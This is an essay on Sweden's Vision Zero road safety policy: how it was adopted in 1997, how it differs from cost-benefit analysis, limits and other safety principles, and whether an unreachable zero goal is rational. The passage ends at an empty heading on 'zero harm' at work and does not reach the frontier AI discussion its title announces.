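# Vision Zero: the goal of no road deaths, its results, and whether it suits frontier AI

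## How Sweden came to adopt zero road deaths as its goal

Vision Zero is a road safety policy that Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, adopted on 9 October 1997. Its long-term goal is that nobody dies or is seriously injured on the roads. Its creators assumed that drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would keep making mistakes. They proposed that those who design and run the road system (road authorities, municipalities, vehicle makers, the police and commercial transport operators) should arrange roads, vehicles and speeds so that ordinary mistakes no longer kill people.

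Sweden then had about 600 road deaths a year. *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997), an English extract from the ministry memorandum that prepared the policy, put the number of injured at 60,000 to 80,000 a year, of whom 12,000 to 15,000 needed a hospital stay. Some 200,000 Swedes reported chronic conditions acquired in traffic. The death rate had been higher in earlier decades. *Public Road Safety Policy Change and Its Implementation* (Belin, 2012), Matts-Åke Belin's doctoral thesis on the policy, traces its rise from 8.4 per 100,000 inhabitants in 1950 to a peak of 17 in 1965. A long decline began around 1970.

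### Blaming the driver

The Riksdag first set national road safety goals in 1982 and renewed them in 1988 and 1993. The goals had no end point, but called for deaths and injuries to fall continuously, along with the risk for every group of road users, with the largest reductions for pedestrians and cyclists. In practice, the work went largely into changing road users' behavior by reducing drunk driving and speeding and getting more cyclists to wear helmets.

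Sweden's Road Traffic Ordinance also required road users to take whatever care the circumstances demanded to avoid an accident, but it put no matching duty on the people who designed the roads. Most countries have similar rules. *Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999) points out that if everyone must drive so as to avoid accidents, at least one person has by definition broken the rule whenever an accident happens.

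Road safety professionals commonly held that the driver caused about 95% of crashes. That figure should be read with the legal rule in mind, because investigators will find an offender if every crash must legally have one. The figure also doesn't explain why one driver's lapse only dents the car while another's kills someone, which depends a good deal on what the car hits and how fast.

The public mostly shared the official view. Belin and colleagues report that hardly anyone found road deaths acceptable, but that people blamed them on individuals who could not or would not drive properly. Many therefore opposed general measures, especially lower speed limits, though women were distinctly more supportive of those than men were.

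Road deaths rose from 758 in 1982 to 904 in 1989 under a policy of continuous reduction. They dropped to 772 in 1990, stayed at around 750 for two years, fell steeply between mid-1993 and mid-1994, and then levelled off, with 572 in 1995. The preliminary figure for 1996 was 525. Belin and colleagues attributed little of the decline since 1989 to safety work. Traffic had stopped growing, petrol had become more expensive, and fewer young people, the riskiest drivers, were getting licences. They expected deaths to rise again once the economy recovered.

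### What a life was worth in the road budget

Safety also had to compete for money. *Vision Zero 20 years* (Lindberg, 2017) reports that "balance" was the Swedish Road Administration's guiding word for spending its budget, and that the agency had to weigh safety against the environment, accessibility and cost in each investment.

Cost-benefit analysis is the formal tool for this kind of weighing. An analyst lists everything a project would change (construction costs, travel time, fuel, noise, crashes), puts a price on each item, and recommends the project if the benefits exceed the costs. Most of these items already have a price or something close to one, but deaths do not, so economists use the value of a statistical life, the amount of money an analysis assigns to preventing one expected death.

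To value preventing a death, researchers ask how much people would pay for a small cut in their own risk and scale the answer up, so the figure is not the price of any particular person. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay SEK 120 to lower their risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay SEK 12 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die. Belin and colleagues give roughly that figure for Sweden in 1995. Analysts then added the costs of medical care, net lost production, administration and property damage, which brought the value of preventing a death to SEK 12.9 million. The same method gave SEK 2.4 million for an average serious injury and SEK 140,000 for a mild one.

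In a hypothetical example, rebuilding a junction would cost SEK 20 million and prevent one death and two serious injuries over its lifetime. Preventing the death is valued at SEK 12.9 million and preventing the injuries at SEK 4.8 million. The total benefit of SEK 17.7 million is less than the cost, so the junction is not rebuilt. If the new layout would also slow traffic, drivers' lost time counts against it too. The same method can favour a higher speed limit if the time saved is worth SEK 30 million and one additional death is expected. There is a serious reason for this approach, since money spent on a poor project cannot be spent on a better one. But a planner who applies it correctly may decide not to prevent a death that they foresee and know how to prevent.

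### Tingvall's answer

In 1995, shortly after Claes Tingvall became director of traffic safety at the Road Administration, a car aquaplaned on the E4 motorway in southern Stockholm and struck a concrete foundation roof-first, killing five young people. The Road Administration had put the foundation there to hold a lamp post. As Lindberg tells it, Tingvall called in the regional director, who held the driver responsible and was about to put up an identical one. Tingvall recalls that leaving it out would have looked like an admission of guilt.

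A small group was already asking why roads worked like this. It included Roger Johansson and Lars Stenborg, Tingvall's colleagues at the Road Administration; Maria Krafft and Anders Kullgren, who worked at the insurer Folksam; and Anders Lie, a consultant there. Tingvall had also come to doubt the common professional view that most victims were drunk or reckless drivers. Most were people who had made small mistakes, according to a BBC article summarised by NRSO (2024), a Greek university's road safety observatory.

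Their favourite comparison was between road travel and flying, where a passenger with a cheap ticket does not worry that the airline has saved money by leaving out the second pilot. Belin and colleagues make a similar point about railways and industry, where safety depends more on the design of the system than on everyone behaving well. They also give Swedish death rates from the early 1990s.

| Means of transport | Deaths per billion kilometres travelled |
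|---|---|
| Moped | 81.7 |
| Motorcycle | 77.3 |
| Private aviation | 70 |
| On foot | 44.6 |
| Bicycle | 20.8 |
| Car, driver | 5.8 |
| Car, passenger | 3.6 |
| Bus, rural roads | 0.1 |
| Train (state railways) | 0.07 |
| Commercial airlines | 0 |

Per kilometre, a car driver's risk was more than eighty times that of someone on a train. Small private planes killed people at about twelve times the rate for car drivers, so flying is not inherently safe. Belin and colleagues acknowledge that the safe modes have professional operators and equipment that catches their errors. This supports Tingvall's case that safety depends on the system, but it also shows how hard his approach would be to apply to roads, where nearly everyone is an amateur and amateurs can't all be kept from driving.

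In January 1995 Ines Uusmann, the new minister of communications, visited the Road Administration's head office in Borlänge and asked what goal Sweden should have for road safety. Tingvall answered that it should be zero deaths. According to Lindberg, a few seconds of silence followed before Uusmann said "Good." That night the agency's director-general, Per Anders Örtendahl, came to Tingvall's office to warn him that a traffic safety director who talked about zero deaths would not last long.

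Lindberg was writing an anniversary book for an engineering consultancy, with Tingvall as the main source, and the story reads like one that has been told many times. Lindberg also dates the crash only to 1995, so it may have strengthened the idea rather than started it. Tingvall gives a less tidy account in *Vision zero: How it all started* (2022), warning that an initiator cannot be objective and admitting that there was no plan at the outset, "not even an ideology or well-developed idea". Tingvall ranks the minister's immediate acceptance as the most fundamental event. If that is right, much of the reasoning for the goal came after the minister had accepted it.

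Dutch researchers had set out a similar programme, called Sustainable Safety, in 1992. It also started from the fact that people make mistakes, and fitted roads to that. The Dutch programme aimed for percentage reductions in casualties, while the Swedes introduced the goal of zero.

### From memorandum to vote

Uusmann made road safety one of the ministry's three priorities, beside the environment and new technology. Trafikverket, the Road Administration's successor, writes in its history *Origin and Background Vision Zero* that many people were sceptical when the vision first became public in 1995. That autumn the government commissioned a set of inquiries from the Road Administration, which brought in the police, the local authorities' association and the National Society for Road Safety. The government declared 1996 Road Safety Year, and the minister led two large seminars. The results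 went into a ministry memorandum, Ds 1997:13, the first official text to put Vision Zero in political terms.

The proposal presented zero deaths as the logical conclusion of existing Swedish policy, which required deaths to fall continually. Strictly, this does not follow, since a number can fall forever without reaching zero, but it made a radical change look like a clarification. The proposal was more open about what was new. It would change the question from "what can we do?" to "what must we do?" and shift ultimate responsibility for safety from road users to the designers of the system. It said that predicting when Sweden might reach zero, or at what cost, was neither possible nor particularly meaningful.

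The ministry sent the proposal out for comment, as Swedish governments do before legislating. Most of the bodies that replied liked zero as a long-term aim. Lindberg names two that were strongly critical: the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and VTI, the state's own road and transport research institute. The government still presented Bill 1996/97:137 on 22 May 1997. *Visions, Targets & Strategies* (1997), a newsletter from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), greeted the strategy as radical and the political commitment behind it as unprecedented.

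The objection raised in the Riksdag was about money. According to the record of the 9 October sitting (Riksdagen, 1997), Birgitta Wistrand of the centre-right Moderates backed the vision but complained that the government had declined to estimate its long-term cost. Wistrand argued that if the Road Administration could price traffic injuries at SEK 20 billion, somebody could work out what the vision might be allowed to cost. Wistrand accepted that human life was beyond price but said there had to be a limit on what the policy could cost. Elisa Abascal Reyes of the Greens also supported the vision, and wanted interim targets and less driving in the big cities. The Left Party's speaker thought the bill very good but wished it had said more about traffic volume.

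Lena Sandlin, speaking for the governing Social Democrats, said the bill set a direction and that concrete measures would follow. One early measure would let municipalities set 30 km/h limits in built-up areas. Sandlin cited an estimate that the lower speeds could cut urban road deaths by 70%. The estimate came from VTI, even though the institute disliked the goal of zero deaths.

Later accounts disagree about the vote. Some call it unanimous, while Tingvall and Haworth, and Trafikverket, describe a large majority. The record fits neither description exactly. The Riksdag held counted votes on a few side issues. The Moderates, who argued that a weight-based tax penalised safe cars, lost by 218 to 66 on the cost of owning heavier cars, and the Greens lost by 271 to 15 on an item about the existing road safety goals. The Riksdag approved the rest of the transport committee's report, including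 the zero goal, without a count, as it does when nobody contests a matter.

So the record shows no opposition to the goal, but it doesn't list who supported it either. "Unanimous" describes the politics better than "large majority", which may come from the 271 to 15 vote. In *Trafiksäkerhet m.m.*, a report from the 1998/99 session, the committee Trafikutskottet unanimously confirmed that the goal stood. By then the Riksdag had also set goals for transport as a whole, and Trafikanalys, the government's transport analysis agency, notes that Vision Zero came to apply to every mode.

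### Who and what the goal covers

In Belin's translation, the goal is that "no-one shall be killed or seriously injured" in road traffic accidents. A second sentence requires the design and function of the road system to be adapted to meet this goal.

Swedish statisticians follow the international convention and count a person as killed if they die within 30 days of a crash. The crash must involve at least one moving vehicle, so a pedestrian who dies after slipping on ice is not counted. Since 2010 they have left suicides out of the official total.

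"Seriously injured" is harder to define because it had two meanings. Police reports classed some crash victims as severely injured, and Sweden had 3,837 such victims in 1996. The policy instead used the term for lasting harm, which Belin and colleagues describe as chronic damage to health, and Tingvall and Haworth as injuries from which the victim does not physically recover within a certain time. A broken arm that heals can be severe in a police report and still fall outside this second meaning. Sweden later defined a serious injury as one that causes at least 1% permanent medical impairment on the scale that insurers use.

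The goal excludes lesser injuries and damaged cars, even though property damage was the largest single item in the cost of Swedish road accidents in 1995, at SEK 5.7 billion out of 14.8 billion. Belin and colleagues left property damage out because they treated road safety as a health problem and wanted the effort to go toward preventing deaths and permanent loss of health.

Aiming to prevent lasting harm rather than crashes changes how engineers should design junctions. Tingvall and Haworth define a safe junction as one where no possible collision leads to lasting harm, and they accept that it may well have more collisions than the junction it replaces.

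## What kind of goal zero is

Vision Zero is an aspirational goal, meaning an end state that people want and use to direct their work but may never fully reach. The Riksdag left every road open when it adopted the goal of zero deaths, and no agency shut anything down when people kept dying in traffic that autumn. An authority that falls short of the goal has to do more, but it doesn't have to stop traffic in the meantime.

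A pass-fail limit is a level of harm or risk above which the rules forbid an activity or product. Legislators can set one at zero too, as the US Congress did in 1958 with the Delaney Clause, which banned food additives found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. A manufacturer whose additive fails can't keep selling it while promising to improve. Some of the argument about Vision Zero, especially the complaint that safety would override everything else, comes from reading the Swedish zero as a pass-fail limit. Tingvall and Haworth somewhat encourage that reading when they write that life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits.

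### Goals before compromises

Governments usually compromise before setting goals for employment. Nearly everyone would like unemployment to be zero, but a finance ministry works out how far it could fall without upsetting other aims for the economy, and announces that level as the goal. A government that reaches that level has succeeded, even though people are still out of work.

A police force aims for no manslaughter in its district next year, rather than for ten cases on the grounds that preventing the tenth would cost too much. Its budget is still limited, so its chiefs have to decide how many detectives they can spare from burglary. But they make that compromise after setting the goal, and nobody thinks the resulting number of killings is the right one.

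The comparison comes from Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023), in *The Vision Zero Handbook*. Belin and Tingvall, who helped create the policy, are two of the book's four editors, so it is a friendly source. Another editor, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, distinguishes "restricted" goal-setting, where people compromise before setting the goal, from "aspirational" goal-setting, where they set the goal first. An aspirational goal can be achievable. The World Health Organization dismissed eradicating smallpox as unrealistic in 1953, took it on in 1958 and declared the world free of the disease in 1980.

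Vision Zero put road deaths in the same category as manslaughter, where no number is considered acceptable, rather than unemployment, where some level is. *This is Vision Zero*, a short statement from the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), makes the same point by comparing roads with workplaces and other kinds of transport. Planners still make trade-offs, but under Vision Zero they are supposed to treat each one as a temporary concession and replace it as soon as they can do better.

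Beate Elvebakk, a Norwegian researcher, has objected that this may make little difference, because an agency that wants as few serious crashes as possible and an agency that wants none will both do all they can.

Hansson's example of unguarded railway crossings is a partial answer. Suppose a country has many of them in thinly populated areas, and gates at all of them would save several lives a year but cost far too much. A cost-benefit analyst concludes that the gates are not worth building. Planners who aim at zero conclude that the gates are worth having but that they can't afford them yet. Nobody builds any gates this year, but engineers who are told "not yet" have a reason to look for a cheaper gate. The analyst could reply that if someone invents one, it will pass the cost-benefit test too. So the disagreement is about whether anyone will be trying to bring the price down. The example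 illustrates how a goal of zero could lead organisations to try, but it doesn't prove that they would.

### Where zero fits among safety principles

Hansson sorts the rules of thumb that guide safety work into three groups. Aspiration principles concern how safe people should try to be. Error tolerance principles concern how to limit the harm from a failure, for example by giving a lift brakes that grip the guide rails if the cable snaps. Evidence evaluation principles, such as the precautionary principle, concern what to do when the evidence is uncertain. An organisation can follow all three kinds at once. The goal of zero is an aspiration principle, while much of the engineering that Swedish planners use to pursue it applies error tolerance principles.

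The main aspiration principles differ most clearly in when they allow an authority to stop.

| Principle | What the authority must do | When it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vision | Work toward a state with none of a stated harm | When the harm no longer occurs |
| Continuous improvement | Do better than last time | Never |
| As low as reasonably achievable | Make every reduction that has a reasonable cost | When the next reduction would cost too much |
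| Best available technology | Use the most effective technology on offer | After installing it, until something better appears |
| Risk or exposure limit | Stay below the limit | As soon as it is below |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Adopt measures with benefits greater than their costs | When no remaining measure passes |

Hansson calls the first four "improvement principles", because people who follow them keep looking for safety gains as long as any are possible. Limits are "acceptance principles", which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Cost-benefit analysis is a "weighing principle".

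Continuous improvement began in American factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, became famous in Japan as *kaizen*, and later spread through hospitals. Sweden's road safety goals from 1982 were of this type. Under this approach, a planner starts from today's roads and looks for the next step, whereas Tingvall and Haworth wanted planners to start from the finished, safe system and work back. The two approaches can lead to different roads. For example, widening a narrow road may reduce the number of crashes, but drivers then go faster and the remaining crashes are more violent. A planner working back from zero deaths would instead spend the money on separating the lanes, which would not have to be undone later.

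"As low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, comes from radiation protection. During the Manhattan Project, the radiologist Robert Stone had to set tolerable doses for workers and reported that nobody knew of a safe one. He proposed keeping exposures as low as practically possible instead. Radiation rules now combine this duty with fixed upper limits on each person's dose, so a reactor operator must meet a pass-fail limit and still keep reducing doses below it. An aspiration and a limit can therefore work together, but Vision Zero came with no upper limit on how dangerous a road could be.

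How much ALARA requires depends on the word "reasonably". Bo Lindell and Dan Beninson, two leading experts on radiation protection, argued in 1981 that the duty ends, in each situation, where a further reduction would cost more than it is worth. But they thought even the smallest dose should be reduced if doing so was cheap. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested an upper and a lower limit. Under these limits, employers must reduce a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 whatever the cost, and may ignore a risk below one in a million. They have to weigh what is reasonable only for risks in between.

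Hansson thinks the floor weakens the principle, because it excuses an employer from removing a small risk even when that would take almost no effort. Lindell and Beninson's version creates a problem for Hansson's own classification. If the duty ends where costs exceed benefits, ALARA is very close to cost-benefit analysis, and it isn't obvious that it belongs in the same category as zero.

Unlike a fixed limit, a standard based on the "best available technology" (BAT) becomes stricter as engineers invent better equipment. Britain's Alkali Act of 1874 already required factory owners to use the "best practicable means" of keeping noxious gases out of the air, and the European Union now bases its emission standards for large industrial plants on the best available techniques. But some regulators have taken "available" to mean "affordable", which weakens the standard. Companies can then buy technology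 that is better than the "best available", which people in the field call "beyond BAT". Another weakness is that an operator can comply by installing the right equipment, however much harm remains.

Limits also tend to make a compromise permanent. In 1987 US regulators set the limit for benzene, which causes cancer, at one part per million in workplace air, because they considered anything lower too expensive for the petrochemical, coke and coal industries. Those industries employed only 2.2% of the workers exposed to benzene. The other roughly 230,000 got the same weak protection, although their employers could have afforded better. Hansson also rejects the idea that a risk is acceptable just because it is tiny. A hidden bomb with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a stranger poses less risk than many car journeys, but nobody should accept that risk, because it serves no purpose.

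Planners can weigh costs and still hold a zero goal if they use cost-effectiveness analysis. They work out what each measure would cost per life saved and start with the cheapest. This gives them an order of work without setting a limit on the cost of saving a life.

Hansson thinks zero goals have the advantage that people can't easily water them down, as they have done with words like "reasonably" and "available". That seems too generous, because people can still narrow what they count. Some engineers say a factory has "zero discharge" if it releases no waste water, even when it dries the waste and sends it to a landfill that may leak. Reaching zero on the wrong measure can also give people false reassurance. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had reportedly gone six years without injuries or incidents before the explosion of April 2010, which killed eleven workers and had different causes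 from everyday workplace accidents. Deaths are harder to redefine than discharges, though even Sweden's count of road deaths changed when statisticians excluded suicides.

### Zero visions and zero tolerance

"Zero tolerance" is a pass-fail rule for individual conduct, not a stricter version of Vision Zero. The phrase entered American crime policy in 1983, when the US Navy reassigned forty submarine sailors for using drugs. A district attorney in San Diego used it in 1986 for a programme to prosecute every drug offender, however minor the offence. The customs service then adopted zero tolerance, but abandoned it after its officers seized two research ships in 1990 over small amounts of marijuana.

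By 1993 schools across the United States had zero-tolerance rules on drugs and weapons. One ten-year-old's mother put a small knife in her lunchbox to cut an apple. The girl handed it to a teacher as soon as she found it, and the school suspended her. An eleven-year-old died because his school's drug rules did not let him bring his inhaler. The people applying such rules had to punish the first breach regardless of how serious it was.

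Under Vision Zero, if a driver drifts across the centre line and hits an oncoming car, the police may still prosecute, but the road authority has to ask why nothing separated the lanes. Zero-tolerance policies also have a poor record, as far as one can compare such different things. Researchers have linked school suspensions to higher risks of dropping out and of later crime. Severe crime fell about as much in San Diego, where the police had moved to a more community-oriented approach, as in New York under zero tolerance.

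An organisation can shift from one to the other while keeping the same slogan. The US construction industry launched a "zero injury" target in 1993, after detailed studies of how accidents happened on building sites. But the programme also relied heavily on making workers comply, and barred anyone who failed a drug test from the site for 60 days. The head of Bechtel, one of the country's largest builders, said that accidents come mainly from someone's unsafe behaviour and that correcting the behaviour is the only way to reach zero. Tingvall's group wanted to get rid of a very similar view of road crashes.

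### Direction, degree and date

An aspirational goal can still be precise. In *When is a goal rational?* (2005), Edvardsson and Hansson, two of the handbook's editors, proposed that a useful goal should be precise, possible to evaluate, possible to approach, and motivating. Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues divide precision into direction, degree and time, and give three sample goals.

- **Direction only:** fewer people should die on the roads.
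- **Direction and degree:** nobody should die on the roads.
- **Direction, degree and time:** road deaths should fall by 5% a year between 2020 and 2030.

Vision Zero's creators set the goal of reducing road deaths to zero but deliberately gave no date for reaching it. Tingvall and Haworth write, "Zero is not a target to be achieved by a certain date". They describe it as a picture of the best state of the road system, from which planners can derive strategies and then targets.

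Rosencrantz (2006) pointed out in *Rational policy goals* that without a deadline it is never too late to reach zero, so nobody can show that the policy has failed. A government that misses an interim target can replace it with an easier one and remain consistent with the goal. Rosencrantz saw a danger of stagnation in this, but suspected that the lack of a deadline might also give the policy the flexibility it needed.

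Progress toward zero is also harder to measure than it looks. The goal covers both deaths and serious injuries, and one can fall while the other rises. Rosencrantz found that Swedish deaths had fallen since 1997 while serious injuries had not, and that the goal gave no way to decide whether the country was closer to it. Deciding would require setting how many lasting injuries count as much as one death, the kind of calculation that Vision Zero's supporters dislike.

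Interim targets set the dates. The Swedish Government's 1998 transport bill, *Transportpolitik för en hållbar utveckling*, set out long-term goals, including safe traffic, and said that shorter-term interim targets would make them precise. Road deaths were to fall by at least half from their 1996 level by 2007, which meant about 270 a year. Sweden kept its older aim of continuous reduction for every group of road users and added the goal of zero to it.

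In 2009 the Riksdag adopted a target of at most 220 deaths in 2020, half the 2007 level, and a cut of a quarter in serious injuries. According to the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, the European Union's target of halving deaths between 2010 and 2020 would have meant no more than 133 in Sweden. Sweden thus had two different interim targets for the same year on the way to zero deaths.

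The current target is to halve deaths again by 2030, to at most 133, and to reduce serious injuries by another quarter. *Analysis of road safety trends 2022* (Hurtig, Larsson and colleagues, 2023) monitors the work toward it for the Swedish Transport Administration. In May 2026 around 40 organisations published a joint action plan with more than 300 measures because progress was too slow to meet the targets, according to the Swedish research centre SAFER (2026). Progress could be judged too slow only because the targets had a deadline.

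Officials choose these numbers much as a finance ministry chooses a target for unemployment. To find a target that is demanding but possible, they have to estimate how traffic will change, which measures politicians will accept and pay for, and how many lives those measures will save. Sweden therefore uses both ways of setting goals in its road policy. Its target for 2030 is a compromise, intended as a stage on the way to the uncompromised goal of zero.

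### One rural road under each rule

Imagine a rural road 21 kilometres long, with two lanes, no barrier between them and a speed limit of 90 km/h. It carries 2,000 cars a day, each with one person inside. Engineers expect two people to die on it in the next ten years, or eight in forty years. Of those eight, six would die in head-on crashes, one in a crash with a roadside tree and one at a junction. The engineers have three safety measures to choose from.

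| Measure | Cost | Deaths prevented in forty years |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trees and boulders from the roadside | SEK 3 million | 1 |
| Build a barrier between the lanes | SEK 120 million | 6 |
| Lower the speed limit to 70 km/h | 4 minutes more per trip | 4 |

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the Swedish value of SEK 12.9 million for preventing a death, the British risk limits and the speeds that Tingvall and Haworth recommend. The sums leave out injuries and treat a krona in forty years as equal to one today.

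**Under a zero limit**, the authority closes the road, because no combination of the three measures would bring the expected deaths there to zero. It would also have to close almost every other road in the country, including those drivers would use as a detour.

**A limit above zero.** Drivers make 7.3 million trips on the road in ten years, so two deaths in that time amount to one in every 3.65 million trips. Someone who commutes both ways on the road 220 days a year has a yearly risk of dying there of about one in 8,300. If the limit is a yearly risk of one in 1,000, the road meets it and the authority can leave the road as it is.

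**As low as reasonably achievable.** The commuter's risk is far above one in a million, so even under the British scheme the authority has to consider reducing it. Clearing the roadside costs SEK 3 million per life saved, which is clearly reasonable. The barrier costs SEK 20 million per life saved. An official who follows Lindell and Beninson will refuse it because that is more than SEK 12.9 million, but one willing to pay extra for safety might insist on it.

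Under a **best available technology** standard, the authority builds the barrier, unless someone interprets "available" as "affordable". Once it has built the barrier, it has complied, even though it has done nothing about the tree or the junction.

**Continuous improvement.** The authority might clear the roadside, which lowers the expected deaths in ten years from 2 to 1.75. This satisfies the principle for now, and the authority has no particular reason to choose the barrier next.

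**Cost-benefit analysis.** Clearing the roadside costs SEK 3 million and prevents one death, valued at SEK 12.9 million, so the authority does it. The barrier would cost SEK 120 million and prevent six deaths, valued at SEK 77.4 million, so the authority doesn't build it. The lower limit would prevent four deaths, valued at SEK 51.6 million, but add 1.95 million hours to drivers' journeys over forty years. At SEK 100 an hour, that time is worth SEK 195 million, so the authority rejects the lower limit too. The road stays at 90 km/h, and the analyst regards the seven deaths still expected as too expensive to prevent.

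**Vision Zero.** The authority keeps the road open but clears the roadside and lowers the limit to 70 km/h at once. It chooses 70 because Tingvall and Haworth give that as the highest speed at which a well-designed car can protect belted occupants in a head-on crash. Tingvall and Haworth also propose rating every road on its roadsides, lane separation, junctions and protection for people outside cars, with intermediate grades to record small improvements. The road's rating has improved, but the authority still records it as failing because it expects more deaths there. It adds the barrier to its rebuilding programme, behind roads where the same money would save more lives. The barrier also needs a planned year for the interim target to be meaningful.

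The lower limit also changes the economics of the barrier. With the lanes separated, the authority can let drivers return to 90 km/h or faster between junctions, which saves them most of the four minutes. By the analyst's own figures, that time is worth up to SEK 195 million, so SEK 120 million for the barrier looks like a good price. Tingvall and Haworth mean something like this when they say that safer roads allow greater mobility. An economist would answer that the authority created this benefit by first making everyone drive slower.

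The schedule is the weak point, because the government can raise the limit back to 90 if the money for the barrier never comes and drivers complain loudly enough about the slow journey. The road will then be just as dangerous as it was under cost-benefit analysis, but the authority will still classify it as failing.

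## Whether it makes sense to aim at an unreachable number

Critics called zero unrealistic before the Riksdag had even voted on it. When the ministry sent its proposal out for comment, the county council of Jämtland and the municipality of Täby both objected that reaching zero would take far too much money and administration. Later critics turned the complaint into an argument that the goal is irrational:

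1. A rational goal guides people's work and motivates them to do it.
2. A goal that nobody can reach does neither.
3. Nobody can reach zero road deaths.
4. So zero road deaths is not a rational goal.

Vision Zero's defenders mostly accept the first premise, since their own tests for a good goal include whether it guides and motivates people. They dispute the second, and some also dispute the third.

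### Whether zero is out of reach

Morgan, a critic of the policy in the Australian state of Victoria, looked at fatal and serious crashes in six areas between 2012 and 2016 and concluded in 2018 that 25% to 30% of such crashes would probably never go away, even with widespread automatic braking and lower urban speed limits. Morgan cites no publication with the details, so readers can't check the figure. It also covers only known measures.

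Some Australian companies mistakenly reason that if they can get through one day without an injury, they can get through 365. Sweden had 221 road deaths in 2019, or about 0.6 a day. If deaths fell on days at random, about 55% of days would pass without one, but the chance of a whole year without one would be about one in 10⁹⁶.

The same arithmetic makes "reaching zero" ambiguous. Suppose Swedish roads became so safe that engineers expected only one death a year. More than a third of years would then pass without any, purely by chance, even though the roads could still kill people. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, warned in 2000 that a badly run organisation can avoid accidents for years by luck and a well-run one can still have them, so a low count is weak evidence of safety.

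The critics have a stronger case if they mean that the risk itself will never be zero, which seems right for as long as people travel at speed. Trafikverket's *How dreams can become reality*, published for the policy's twentieth anniversary, recalls that people called the goal an "empty utopia" and says they were wrong. Its evidence is that Sweden had made considerable progress, but a critic can accept that and still say that Sweden will never get to zero.

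### Getting closer

*Vision Zero – Is it irrational?* (Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson, 2007) argues that a rational goal need only be approachable, meaning that people can get closer to achieving it. Political movements have pursued freedom and justice for centuries without expecting to achieve them fully, and it would be odd to tell them to choose easier goals. A year earlier, Rosencrantz had concluded that the Swedish goal is rational because it guides action, despite problems with measuring progress toward it.

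Aiming at zero works for road deaths because each step toward it is worth having. A country that prevents nine-tenths of its road deaths has saved those lives even if it never prevents the rest. This isn't true of goals that have no value unless fully reached, such as swimming to an island.

But a goal can be approachable without being the best one to set. A finance ministry can also approach zero unemployment, yet most ministries prefer another target. The reply rebuts the claim that aiming for zero deaths is irrational, but it gives no reason to choose zero over, say, fifty.

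Vagueness seems to be why Vision Zero has sometimes failed to guide people. Elvebakk and Steiro (2009) found that Norwegian politicians, road officials, police and campaigners were fairly free to interpret their country's version in their own ways, some focusing on ethics and others on practical measures. Langeland (2009), also writing about Norway, thought this suited many of those involved, because while the vision stayed abstract, nobody had to settle conflicts between safety and other aims, and politicians could leave those conflicts to officials. An attainable goal can be just as vague, and the usual remedy is to add interim targets with dates and name who must meet them.

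### How hard a goal should be

In 2002, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of research on goals and performance. The studies covered more than 100 kinds of task and over 40,000 people in at least eight countries, some in laboratories and some at work. In a typical experiment, researchers give one group a specific, hard goal, give another an easy goal or just tell it to do its best, and compare how much each group gets done.

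People's performance rose almost linearly with the difficulty of their goals, and levelled off or fell only when they reached the limits of their ability or lost commitment to the goal. People with specific, hard goals also did better than people trying to do their best. In one field study, the drivers of 36 logging trucks had been told to do their best and were loading to about 60% of the legal weight. Latham and a colleague, J. James Baldes, gave them a goal of 94%, and within a few months they were loading to around 90%.

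These findings weaken Elvebakk's objection that aiming at zero may make little difference in practice, because people who are only trying to do their best apparently fail to do much that they could.

The findings don't show that zero is a good goal, though. Locke and Latham's subjects mostly had goals with a deadline, which they could hope to meet by their own effort. Swedish road engineers can't bring deaths to zero this year however hard they work, so as a goal for this year's work, zero is too hard to improve their performance. Sweden's target of at most 133 deaths in 2030 is much more like the goals in the experiments. The research therefore supports demanding interim targets. It supports zero only if zero leads officials to set more demanding interim targets than they otherwise would, which is plausible but which the experiments didn't test.

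Interviews by Roos and Nyberg (2005), at the Swedish research institute VTI, provide a little direct evidence on whether people give up on a goal they think is impossible. They interviewed 20 municipal politicians responsible for road safety, most of whom thought Vision Zero was unrealistic but still important. A few said that a vision nobody could achieve was meaningless, while others considered it the only morally acceptable goal. Twenty interviews about a popular national policy are weak evidence, and they can't show whether the doubters went on to spend less on safer streets.

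The evidence from business is mostly anecdotal. Jack Welch introduced "stretch goals" at General Electric in the early 1980s to make employees look for new methods, and companies such as Toyota and Southwest Airlines have done something similar. These firms are successful, and people hear less about firms that set such goals and failed. Sitkin and colleagues argued in 2011 that stretch goals mainly help organisations that are already doing well and have resources to spare, but that struggling organisations are the most likely to try them. Sweden was closer to the well-resourced group when it adopted Vision Zero in 1997.

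The second premise is therefore too strong. People can take direction from a goal they never expect to reach, and many stay committed to it, but they probably need nearer goals to work toward. This does not answer a milder objection from Allsop (2016), in *Vision Zero is flawed, but we should harness its spirit*, that talk of eliminating road deaths risks distracting people from the harder work of continuing to reduce them.

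### Nelson's firm

Emmit Nelson, who chaired the American construction industry's task force on zero accidents, defended the goal of zero in 1996 with an imaginary company. It has 100 employees, and last year five injuries were serious enough to keep someone off work. The owner announces a goal of two for the coming year, and everyone seems to approve. Nelson argues that on the first working day of January, each of the 100 employees thinks the goal allows them to have such an injury.

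Any target above zero leaves room for somebody to get hurt, and the owner who announces it can't say who. An owner who wants to tell every worker that the target doesn't allow for their injury has to announce zero.

The example of a company that aims for two injuries a year gives no evidence about injuries, because it includes no data on whether such firms do worse than firms that aim for zero. Workers don't get careless with their own hands because the company is still below its target. The example is more believable as a story about managers. A manager who reaches November with only one injury recorded might put off an expensive repair because the target allows another.

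But if the goal is zero injuries in a year and someone breaks a leg in the second week of January, the company has already failed, and a manager who cares only about the goal has no reason to prevent more injuries until the next year. With a goal of two, the company could still succeed. Nelson's reasoning would also count against Sweden's interim targets, since a target of 133 still allows many deaths. Sweden's answer is that 133 is a step towards zero, but Nelson's owner could say the same about two.

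Burnham, writing for American safety professionals, objects to setting a target of zero injuries just because every injury is unacceptable. Great golfers, Burnham points out, do not set out to make 18 eagles in a round. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a golfer who misses an eagle hurts nobody. But Burnham is right that a company can regard every injury as unacceptable and still manage by a target other than zero.

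### "Zero harm" at work

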